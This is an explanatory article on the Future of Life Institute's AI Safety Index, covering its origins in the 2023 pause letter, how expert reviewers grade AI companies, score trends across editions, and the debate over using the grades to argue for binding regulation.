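# The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index: why it was started and what it is for

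## How the Future of Life Institute came to grade AI companies

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, gathers evidence on how each company handles safety, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades from A+ to F. FLI released the first edition on 11 December 2024 and has since released three more, named Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026.

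FLI was founded in 2014 and began grading AI companies only later. Its stated task is to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks" (Hardin, 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). Its president is Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who does AI research, and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In 2017 FLI organised a conference at Asilomar, California, where participants drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of norms for the field. It then built up a policy operation in Washington and Brussels, though it is best known for a letter.

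### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the labs would not agree to it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance with them. The letter also proposed legislation to create new regulatory authorities for AI, track large computing facilities and establish liability for harm. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

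In *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the pause had "never materialized" and that the race between AI companies had, if anything, intensified. It also told the British government, in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), that no company had developed the shared protocols.

Tegmark nevertheless considered the letter a success. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), the interviewer pointed out that nobody had paused, and Tegmark replied that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, and by that measure he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". He cited US Senate hearings and politicians who now felt comfortable raising the subject.

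This is a generous reading of the letter, whose first demand was that labs stop at once. It better fits the fallback demand for government action. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a strengthened draft of the European Union's AI law, congressional hearings and emergency meetings at the White House. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since GPT-4 and its competitors were in the news anyway. Some signatories were less pleased than Tegmark. In the same statement, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that there had been much talk and too little action. No new laws had passed, and no major company had committed to openness about its training data.

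FLI's September 2023 statement also included a list of questions for AI companies about the risks their systems pose, the limits of existing safeguards and the steps they were taking to guarantee safety. FLI urged policymakers, journalists and members of the public to put these questions to the companies. The survey that FLI now sends to companies for the Index appears to derive from that list, though FLI has not described it that way.

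### A scorecard for policies

The Future of Life Institute published its first scorecard, which graded proposals for governing AI, on 30 October 2023, two days before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) gave each of 17 proposals a tick or a cross on 12 requirements, drawing on research by Peter Park of MIT. The proposals ranged from President Biden's executive order on AI to the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which met only the requirement not to advocate the replacement of humanity.

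Two of the rows show what FLI was looking for. One covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the other covers FLI's own proposal, the Safety Standards Policy. Anthropic's policy is a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. FLI called the two policies directly comparable because both sort AI systems into four levels of danger, with stricter precautions for each higher level.

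| Requirement | Anthropic's policy | FLI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Specific safety measures, binding or not | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of AI systems | No | Yes |
| Independent safety audits | No | Yes |
| Developer has to demonstrate safety | No | Yes |
| Numerical limits on risk | No | Yes |
| Liability for harm | No | Yes |
| Limits on computing power | No | No |
| No exemption for open-source models | Yes | Yes |
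| No exemption for large language models | Yes | Yes |
| No exemption for military AI | Yes | Yes |
| International regulatory body | No | Yes |
| No call to replace humans with AI | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's policy gets five ticks and FLI's gets eleven. Only the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development altogether gets all twelve. Anthropic's and FLI's policies differ on six requirements, three of which no voluntary company policy could meet, because a company cannot set up a public register, write liability law or found an international regulator by itself. Anthropic's crosses for audits, burden of proof and numerical limits are more informative, because a company could take on those duties alone.

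FLI said openly that it had concentrated on enforceable requirements because competitive pressure made voluntary guidelines unlikely to suffice. Under its own proposal, national authorities would have audited systems at the second level of danger and approved a numerical bound on the risk of major harm at the third. At the fourth level, where systems might match human experts at all economically valuable mental work, an international agency would have had to certify a formal proof of safety. FLI still called for a pause, in the form of an immediate halt to any system that did not meet these standards, whereas Anthropic's policy, as FLI described it, let development continue as long as the company considered it safe.

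By the autumn of 2023 FLI had a scorecard format, but it had written the criteria, graded the proposals and entered one of its own. For the Index, FLI would still write the criteria, but it would not do the grading or submit an entry.

### Other people's comparisons

By then companies had also begun to publish material that outsiders could grade. On 27 October 2023 six leading AI companies released their safety policies at the British government's request, and the government issued a list of best practices the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 academics, regulation experts and technical researchers, compared the policies with the list.

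Three longer-running projects had also started before December 2024. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published its Foundation Model Transparency Index, on how much developers disclose about their models, in October 2023 and again in May 2024. On his website AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who had also worked on the comparison of safety policies, evaluated what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rated the companies' published safety frameworks. In *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute acknowledges all three as continuing inspirations, and the Index now uses SaferAI's set of indicators for one of its domains.

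The Index was broader than any of these projects. It assessed present-day harms, safety frameworks, corporate governance, openness and plans for controlling future AI together. It also used a panel of outside experts to do the grading and reported the results as school grades, which readers can understand without technical knowledge.

FLI has not said that it started the Index because the labs did not pause as its letter had asked. That inference has some support from what FLI did in 2023, when it complained that companies had not written the protocols it asked for, pressed them to answer questions in public and urged the British government to open their safety plans to scrutiny by other governments. Grading companies was a natural next step. But by late 2024 there was also far more to grade than in March 2023, and others had shown that it could be done, so FLI might well have started an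 index even if the labs had paused for six months.

### The first edition

FLI recruited seven volunteer reviewers for the 2024 edition. They were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (a Turing Award winner), Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj; Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University; Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode Justice. Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter. FLI said it drew mainly on academia to reduce conflicts of interest with industry.

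The reviewers assessed six companies on 42 indicators, an indicator being one item of company practice on which FLI collects evidence. FLI sorted the indicators into six groups, or domains. TIME reported that the harms under review ran from carbon emissions to an AI system going rogue. These are the results, as the Future of Life Institute published them in *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024):

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Zhipu AI | xAI | Meta |
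|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C | D+ | D+ | D | D- | F |
| Overall score | 2.13 | 1.55 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C+ | D+ | D+ | D | D |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | D- | F | F | F |
| Governance | C+ | D+ | D+ | D | F | D- |
| Transparency | D+ | D | D- | C | C | F |

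Anthropic's B- for current harms was the only grade above C+ in the table. Every company scored poorly on existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, and the panel judged all their strategies inadequate. The reviewers found that all the flagship models were open to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The ranking did not hold for transparency, where xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI each earned a C, ahead of Anthropic's D+.

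Krueger called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders think AI could end humanity had no strategy to prevent that. Russell said there was plenty of activity under the heading of safety, but it was not yet very effective.

### From evidence to grade

FLI's staff begin the grading process by collecting public information about each company, such as research papers, policy documents, industry reports and news stories. They also send companies a voluntary survey about practices that companies tend not to disclose. The Summer 2025 survey had 34 questions, and companies had about three weeks to reply.

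The evidence then goes to the reviewers, who had it for roughly two weeks in that edition. Each reviewer gives each company a letter grade for a whole domain, with a short justification and recommendations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) set out the rules in more detail than the first edition did. Reviewers grade against fixed performance standards, so companies do not compete for a limited number of good grades. They grade only the domains that match their expertise, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then takes the unweighted average of the six domains as the overall score. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

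To average letter grades, FLI converts them to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. The published figures suggest that it rounds down when converting the average back to a letter. Anthropic's six domain grades from 2024 average 1.87 at face value, yet its overall score was 2.13. The gap makes sense if each letter marks the lowest score that earns it, because the company's actual average would then be higher than its letters imply. On the same reading, a D- starts at 0.7, which puts xAI just above the cutoff in 2024 and Meta, a tenth of a point lower, just below it with an F.

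The expert panel is free to use its judgement in weighing the indicators, so outsiders cannot recompute a domain grade in the Index as they could recount the five ticks for Anthropic's policy in the 2023 scorecard. They can still check the evidence, which FLI publishes with the report, and see whether the grade looks reasonable.

### The stated aims

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worded the purpose of the Index differently from edition to edition. *AI Safety Index* (2024) lists four aims. Promoting robust safety practices and highlighting areas for improvement concern companies, helping people "discern genuine safety measures from empty claims" is for the public, and transparency serves both. In the launch announcement, Tegmark emphasized the public, saying that FLI had started the Index to give people a clear picture of where the labs stood. Bengio thought such evaluations could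 hold companies to their commitments and encourage them to copy more responsible competitors.

By Summer 2025, the emphasis had moved towards companies. The aims of that edition were to strengthen incentives for responsible development and to close the gap between safety commitments and actual conduct. So FLI added a list of improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort" to raise its next grade. Several were specific, such as publishing a full whistleblowing policy.

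In the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute put more emphasis on comparing companies and tracking them over time. It kept its indicators largely stable so that readers could follow each company from one edition to the next, and it wanted the results to be useful to both specialists and general readers. It also presented the Index as external verification, at a time when it believed companies' own assurances were losing credibility. This verification is mainly for the public, though companies can also use it to see whether they have slipped since the last edition.

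FLI reaches lawmakers through the findings and the commentary around the grades, though none of these formulations mentions them. In 2024 the reviewers concluded that, without independent oversight, companies could not resist the profit motive to cut corners. In July 2025 Tegmark cited the new results as evidence that only legally binding safety standards would be enough.

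## How the grades are meant to change what companies do

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024) two days after the first edition came out. The article reports that Max Tegmark wanted the grades to give companies an incentive to improve, not to shame them. He hoped executives would treat the Index as universities treat the U.S. News & World Report rankings. University leaders may not enjoy being ranked, but they want to do better next year. Tegmark also had the companies' own safety researchers in mind. He said colleagues see these researchers as a nuisance when a company feels no outside pressure, but the researchers get resources and respect once they are responsible for the company's reputation.

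Several things have to happen between a published grade and a safer AI system. Tegmark did not set them out one by one, but his argument needs all of these:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| FLI publishes a grade and outsiders notice it | Customers, job applicants, investors or officials treat a company differently because of its grade |
| Executives decide to raise the grade | A better grade is worth more to them than the work costs, including any delay to products |
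| Safety staff get the job, with money and authority | Executives do not simply pass it to the communications department |
| The staff change what the company does | Reviewers can tell a new practice from a better description of an old one |
| The company's systems become safer | The indicators cover the practices that matter most |

In the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. It also left out some practices it considered critical, such as spending on security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), because companies rarely disclose them. A company could therefore neglect these practices without losing marks.

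### What rankings did to law schools

Rankings can change institutions. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the U.S. News ranking, in the paper *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Many deans thought the ranking was a poor measure of a law school, but they responded to it because applicants, employers and alumni used it. A school that fell a few places could lose good students the following year. Schools moved money towards things that would raise their rank, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores.

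Some of the responses had little to do with legal education. Some schools moved applicants with weak scores into part-time programmes, whose students the formula ignored at the time. Others gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed. Careers staff spent hours tracking down graduates to complete the employment figures, which left less time to advise students. This complicates Tegmark's hopes about safety researchers. Careers offices became more important to their schools, but partly because they produced numbers for U.S. News. A safety team responsible for its company's grade could likewise end up spending its time on documents for FLI's reviewers.

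The Index is probably harder to game than the law school ranking. U.S. News uses a formula with fixed weights, so a dean can estimate how much a higher median test score will help. FLI's reviewers use no such formula and can disregard a change that looks cosmetic, but a company also cannot predict how much a real improvement will raise its grade. Reviewers do sometimes give credit for paper commitments. FLI reports that in Summer 2026, four companies without a safety framework still got some credit in that domain for signing safety pledges, which one reviewer dismissed as generic.

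A bigger problem for the analogy is that applicants use the U.S. News ranking to choose a law school, while it is much less clear that people choose a chatbot, or businesses a model supplier, by its safety grade. A law school that drops in the ranking is hurt in the next admissions round. Recruits and officials may care more about safety grades, but the pressure they put on executives is weaker and slower than the pressure applicants put on a dean.

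Universities have also tried refusing to take part in rankings. In November 2022 Yale Law School, which U.S. News had always ranked first, stopped giving it data, and other leading schools followed. U.S. News kept ranking them using public information. FLI likewise uses public information to grade companies that ignore its survey, so a company cannot leave the Index by declining to answer.

### Who answers the survey

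Tegmark himself cites participation in the survey as evidence. Two of six companies answered in 2024. In Summer 2025 three of seven did (OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai). Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in Winter 2025, making it five of eight. In Summer 2026 five of nine answered. Meta joined, while xAI failed to reply for the first time. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not answer either.

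FLI has presented these numbers favourably. In its press release for the Winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". No earlier edition had drawn five responses, but three of the five companies had also responded in the summer. Tegmark went further in July 2026, claiming in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He noted that more than half the companies now took part, after little or no interest at the start, and treated this as proof that they cared.

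Google DeepMind's behaviour fits his account best. In December 2024 it told IEEE Spectrum that its approach to safety went beyond what the Index captured. Within a year it was answering FLI's questions, and it did so again in 2026, evidently because someone at the company had decided that the grade was worth some staff time.

Answering a questionnaire is about the easiest way to improve a grade. Taking part in the survey is itself an indicator, and the answers give reviewers evidence for several others. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed completing the survey first among the progress made by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participation therefore suggests that executives notice the Index, which is an early step in Tegmark's argument, but it doesn't show that they run their companies differently because of it. Tegmark did not tell Axios which companies had held the internal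 discussions or what resulted from them.

### What happened to the scores

If the incentive works, scores should rise over time. These are the overall scores of the seven companies that appear in all of the last three editions:

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
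| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Six of the seven companies scored higher in Summer 2026 than in Summer 2025. The average for all seven rose from 1.40 in Summer 2025 to 1.64 in Winter 2025, then fell to 1.47 in Summer 2026. Of the eight companies graded in Winter 2025 (these seven and Alibaba Cloud), only Meta had a higher score in Summer 2026.

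Small changes in this table mean very little. If five reviewers grade a domain and one raises a company's grade by one step, say from C to C+, the company's overall score rises by about 0.01. Two such changes would account for Anthropic's gain over the year. The letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score dropped by 0.03 points.

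The index itself also changed. FLI used 33 indicators in Summer 2025, 35 in Winter 2025 and 37 in Summer 2026. The two newest cover serious safety incidents and military use of AI, and several companies had poor records on both. Four of the six reviewers from Summer 2025 were still on the panel a year later, and three new ones had joined. A company's score could therefore have moved by a tenth of a point or more without any change in its conduct.

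Meta and xAI moved further than that, in opposite directions. Meta's grades rose or stayed level in five domains and fell only for current harms. It had published a more detailed safety framework, tested its models more thoroughly and answered the survey. Reviewers also noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which explains the improvement at least as well as a wish for better grades. xAI's largest falls were in governance, from C- to F, and information sharing, from C+ to D. Survey answers matter in both domains, so some of its decline may reflect its failure to respond. Its grade for current harms also fell to F. Reviewers criticised it there over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors, a problem that answering the survey would not have fixed.

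xAI is the harder case for Tegmark. It took part in the first three editions, received low grades each time, and then stopped replying. A university that drops down the rankings has a strong reason to recover its place, but a company near the bottom of the Index may conclude that the grades do it no harm.

### The whistleblowing policies

A company's overall score combines too many things to show whether it followed FLI's advice, but a single recommendation is easier to trace. In July 2025 FLI told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, which set out how employees can report wrongdoing and how the company protects them. OpenAI was then the only company in the Index that had published its full policy, which it did in October 2024 after a public row over agreements that restricted what departing staff could say about it. Publishing an existing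 policy takes little effort, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the grades give companies enough incentive to act.

By Summer 2026 one company out of four had published a policy:

| | Position in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has published a policy on breaches of its safety framework |
| Google DeepMind | Has no public policy, but shared details in the survey |
| Meta | Has a policy that only the people it covers can read, and is drafting new rules on AI risks |
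| xAI | Has no public policy, and shared some details in the Winter 2025 survey |

Anthropic's policy is also narrower than what FLI had asked for. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Other policies, which Anthropic had not released, deal with other misconduct. So, strictly speaking, none of the four companies did what FLI recommended.

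Given the timing, the Index may have had some influence on Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the evidence for the Winter edition, records that Anthropic had no public policy but had described its reporting channels on its website. Anthropic wrote in its survey answers, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in full, that it expected to share more in the near future. FLI announced the Winter grades on 2 December and credited Anthropic with this promise. The policy was public by 18 December.

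AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, also called on companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It began its campaign on 30 July 2025, less than two weeks after FLI's recommendation. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists Stuart Russell, one of the Index's reviewers, among the campaign's backers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI lobbied companies privately as well as publicly, and that one responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI also helped FLI research whistleblowing policies for the Index. The two efforts overlapped so much that it is hard to credit either one separately.

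California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, the law bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The digest does not mention a duty to publish a whistleblowing policy.

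SB 53 therefore explains why a company would write or revise a policy in late 2025 better than it explains why Anthropic put its policy online. Meta's case looks more like simple compliance, since the rules it is drafting cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is nearly the statute's exact wording. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers may also have encouraged publication, since it lists posting the policy on a website as one way to make it available to staff.

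AIWI called Anthropic the first company to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, because SB 53 was two weeks from taking effect and AIWI itself was campaigning for publication, although Anthropic had faced no scandal comparable to OpenAI's. Anthropic was probably the easiest of the four companies to persuade, since it had supported SB 53 and already had the highest score in the Index. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same recommendation and faced the same campaign, but kept their policies private.

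Competition may have led to some of the changes Tegmark wanted from the Index. OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy in January 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's example could put pressure on other companies. The new law could again be the explanation instead, since it had taken effect less than two weeks before OpenAI's update.

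Anthropic also gained little from publishing its policy. Its governance grade was A- in Summer 2025, before it had published anything, then B- in the winter and B in Summer 2026. When FLI scored the quality of the policies out of ten, Google's unpublished policy got 5.6, Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. Meta's got 4.7, though reviewers noted that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical book. For this reason, FLI grades reporting culture separately from written policy, which makes it harder for a company to raise its grade with a well-drafted document alone.

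### The retreat from pause commitments

While companies were making these small improvements, four of them weakened a much more important promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all said in their safety frameworks that they would pause if their systems came close to specified danger thresholds. By Summer 2026, FLI's reviewers found, Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if rivals lacked similar ones. Google DeepMind had in effect voided the commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta had also backtracked.

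Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But none offered to go first, and each wanted other well-resourced companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time and on verifiable terms.

The reviewers criticized the retreat harshly, and one wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet all four companies' grades for safety frameworks rose between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026. Anthropic's went from C to B-, OpenAI's from C to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C and Meta's from D+ to C-. One reason is that the companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Another is that the domain covers much besides pausing. FLI had also changed its method. In Summer 2025 it used an assessment by SaferAI, but in Summer 2026 its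 own panel did the scoring, using SaferAI's indicators. Even so, an executive who looked only at the grades would have seen no penalty for dropping the commitment.

Pause commitments differ from whistleblowing policies mostly in how much a company could lose by acting on them. FLI meant its 2025 recommendations to be easy to follow, and a slightly better grade may be enough to persuade a company to follow one. A company that paused unilaterally could lose its position in the market. It is hard to see how a grade could outweigh that, and FLI's case for binding law starts from this problem. In Summer 2026 FLI added restoring pause commitments to its recommendations for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the next edition will be a more direct test of whether grades can influence such commitments.

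### Other indexes

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100, is older and based on a similar idea. Its creators hoped that comparing companies would motivate them to be more open, as Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains. The average score in the first edition was 37, according to Fortune's *Major AI models flunk transparency test* (2023). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025.

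Some of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But returning companies also fell sharply, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and less on industry-wide incentives. FLI's results are compatible with that view. The same three companies have led every edition since Summer 2025, and the one that published a whistleblowing policy was already in first place.

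The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, has better evidence of influence. Since 2022 it has worked with investors to press technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. Its *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) says that some companies acknowledged that this pressure had led them to publish new information or to publish it sooner. Tegmark has not named a company that says the same of the Index. Executives also have more reason to listen to investors than to an outside reviewer. Even with investors' help, the Alliance found considerable gaps in what companies disclosed about how they apply their principles.

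## How the grades are used to argue for binding regulation

FLI only gradually began using the grades to argue for binding law. When the first edition came out, IEEE Spectrum noted that the report made no policy recommendations, although Tegmark already wanted an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. By July 2025, FLI was quoting him on the Index's web page as saying that the findings showed self-regulation "simply isn't working". A year later, the review panel took a similar view in the report's conclusion.

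Tegmark has not set the argument out formally, but it seems to run as follows:

1. The leaders of AI companies admit that their technology could be catastrophic.
2. Independent experts find the companies' voluntary safeguards inadequate.
3. Competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone.
4. Therefore only binding safety standards will work.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least for the leading American companies. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, as Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. In Cumming's Winter 2025 press release, Stuart Russell said that companies admit the risk of losing control could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. These figures are guesses. Reviewers also found that one company, Mistral,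 consistently plays down the danger.

The argument for binding regulation also draws on the Index's findings. In Summer 2026 no company scored above D+ for existential safety, and the panel called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". But the Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A law that only required companies to publish more could therefore raise their grades without making any system safer.

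The weakened pause commitments are strong evidence for the third premise, because several companies now make their promises depend on what rivals do. Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the companies feel "trapped in this race" and that the way out is binding standards "on everyone". But countries compete too. The pause the companies call for would require Chinese developers to stop at the same time, and an American law could not guarantee that.

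Even if all three premises hold, they show only that voluntary measures are not enough, and leave open which kind of law would be. Binding regulation could mean a duty to publish safety plans, compulsory audits or liability for harm, but Tegmark wants something stricter than any of these.

### An FDA for AI

Tegmark explained his proposal at length in late 2025, in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution published the debate as *Superintelligence*. Under the proposal, a developer could release a system only after convincing independent experts with no money at stake that its benefits outweighed its harms.

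The regulator would list outcomes that society will not accept, such as a model that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons, and the company would have to show that the risk of each was small enough. The regulator would not tell companies how to build their systems, and it would not need to define superintelligence. Systems would fall into classes, as drugs do. A translation program would face light requirements because its worst mistake would probably just be embarrassing, while a model that designs DNA or proteins would face much stricter requirements.

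Tegmark expects binding regulation to reverse the commercial incentive. Now, a company that spends six more months on safety tests gives its rivals a six-month lead. If nobody could sell without approval, whoever met the standard first would reach the market first, so safety researchers would help their company win. He pointed to drug companies, which he said spend far more on trials and safety than the roughly 1% he thinks leading AI companies spend on safety.

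His main example was thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it for nausea. Nobody had predicted the harm, so he argued that the law should make companies look for unknown side effects, not just ban known ones. He wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA had refused to approve it, and nearly all of its victims, more than 10,000 of them, were born in other countries, which supports his case better than the version he told.

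Deciding how safe a system would have to be is harder. Tegmark said that anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. In Cumming's release, Russell also cited reactor requirements, but he asked for an annual risk of losing control below one in a hundred million. The two standards differ by a factor of 10,000, and AI companies have no accepted method for calculating whether a system meets either. The Index's reviewers complain that companies rarely quantify their own danger thresholds. Tegmark accepts that nobody could yet make the safety case for superintelligence, and he would be happy to wait 20 years for it.

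### Ball's case against approval

Ball does not think AI should stay unregulated forever. His best argument is that an approval agency created to prevent human extinction could end up protecting incumbents. People can use an AI model for almost anything, so an agency that could block one would have power over much of the economy. Many established businesses and professions stand to lose from AI, and they would press the agency to add their own conditions, such as requiring that a model not eliminate jobs.

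Ball also thinks early rules lock in early assumptions. The FDA judges drugs by their average result in large populations, which works badly for treatments tailored to one patient's cancer. The system is hard to change now because so many people have a stake in it, including those who run the trials. He would rather let courts award damages and let standards develop from experience, then write the good ones into law. He would also guard physical choke points, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders for pathogens.

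Ball himself concedes the main weakness of relying on the courts. If a model helped cause a pandemic with $100 trillion in damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and still leave most of the loss uncompensated. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless, has since won more support. But Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source development.

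Ball said that if enough credible people backed a particular safety test, the companies would probably run it without a law. Human uplift trials, which measure whether a model makes people better at causing serious harm, come close to such a test, and the Index has an indicator for them. In Summer 2025, FLI credited Anthropic with the only human trials of biological risk. A year later, the panel found that no company had run uplift trials on the flagship model under review.

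Ball can be persuaded, however. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks, but supported its successor, SB 53, because by then OpenAI's o1 model had made biological and cyber attacks look like a concrete danger. The Index is less likely to persuade someone like him because it mostly records missing precautions, which matter little to anyone who doubts the danger.

### Mistral and the Chinese companies

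If regulation makes companies safer, one might expect companies from heavily regulated places to score well. In Summer 2026 they did not. These are the six lowest-scoring companies:

| | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | D- | F |
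| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F |

FLI called Mistral's result "European dissonance". eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Tegmark told the news agency AFP he was "very disappointed", since Europe had been a leader in AI safety. He also said Mistral had ignored many requests to answer the survey. Mistral blamed the method, telling Axios that the Index penalises open models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. This may explain why Mistral leaves some safeguards to its customers, but not why it has no safety framework.

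The EU AI Act covers any company that sells AI models in the European Union, wherever it is based, so Anthropic and OpenAI have the same duties there as Mistral. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after FLI stopped collecting evidence. Mistral's score therefore provides very little evidence of what an enforced law would achieve.

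In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained the Chinese companies' grades by saying that the Index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that companies in China rely less on self-governance because the state already regulates AI. FLI now gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules, which require companies to register their algorithms, pass security assessments before release and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. But no binding national rule explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models.

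The grades partly fit this account. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which Chinese law covers in some detail, but failed on risk assessment, which it barely covers. Three companies are too few to prove anything, and DeepSeek scored poorly on both. There is also some tension in FLI's position, because it wants governments to set the rules but, in its recommendations, criticises Chinese companies for "complete passivity" because they leave existential safety to the government.

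Tegmark told Krishan that the top three companies might lead because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on safety the longest, but he declined to speculate. The fuller safety frameworks that companies published ahead of legal deadlines are better evidence that law can raise grades, although the reviewers found few measurable thresholds or independent audits in them.

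### Less regulated than sandwiches

Tegmark often says that AI is less regulated than sandwiches. In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), he said that a health inspector has to check a new sandwich shop's kitchen before it can sell anything, but a company could release superintelligence without any approval. He called AI "basically not regulated at all".

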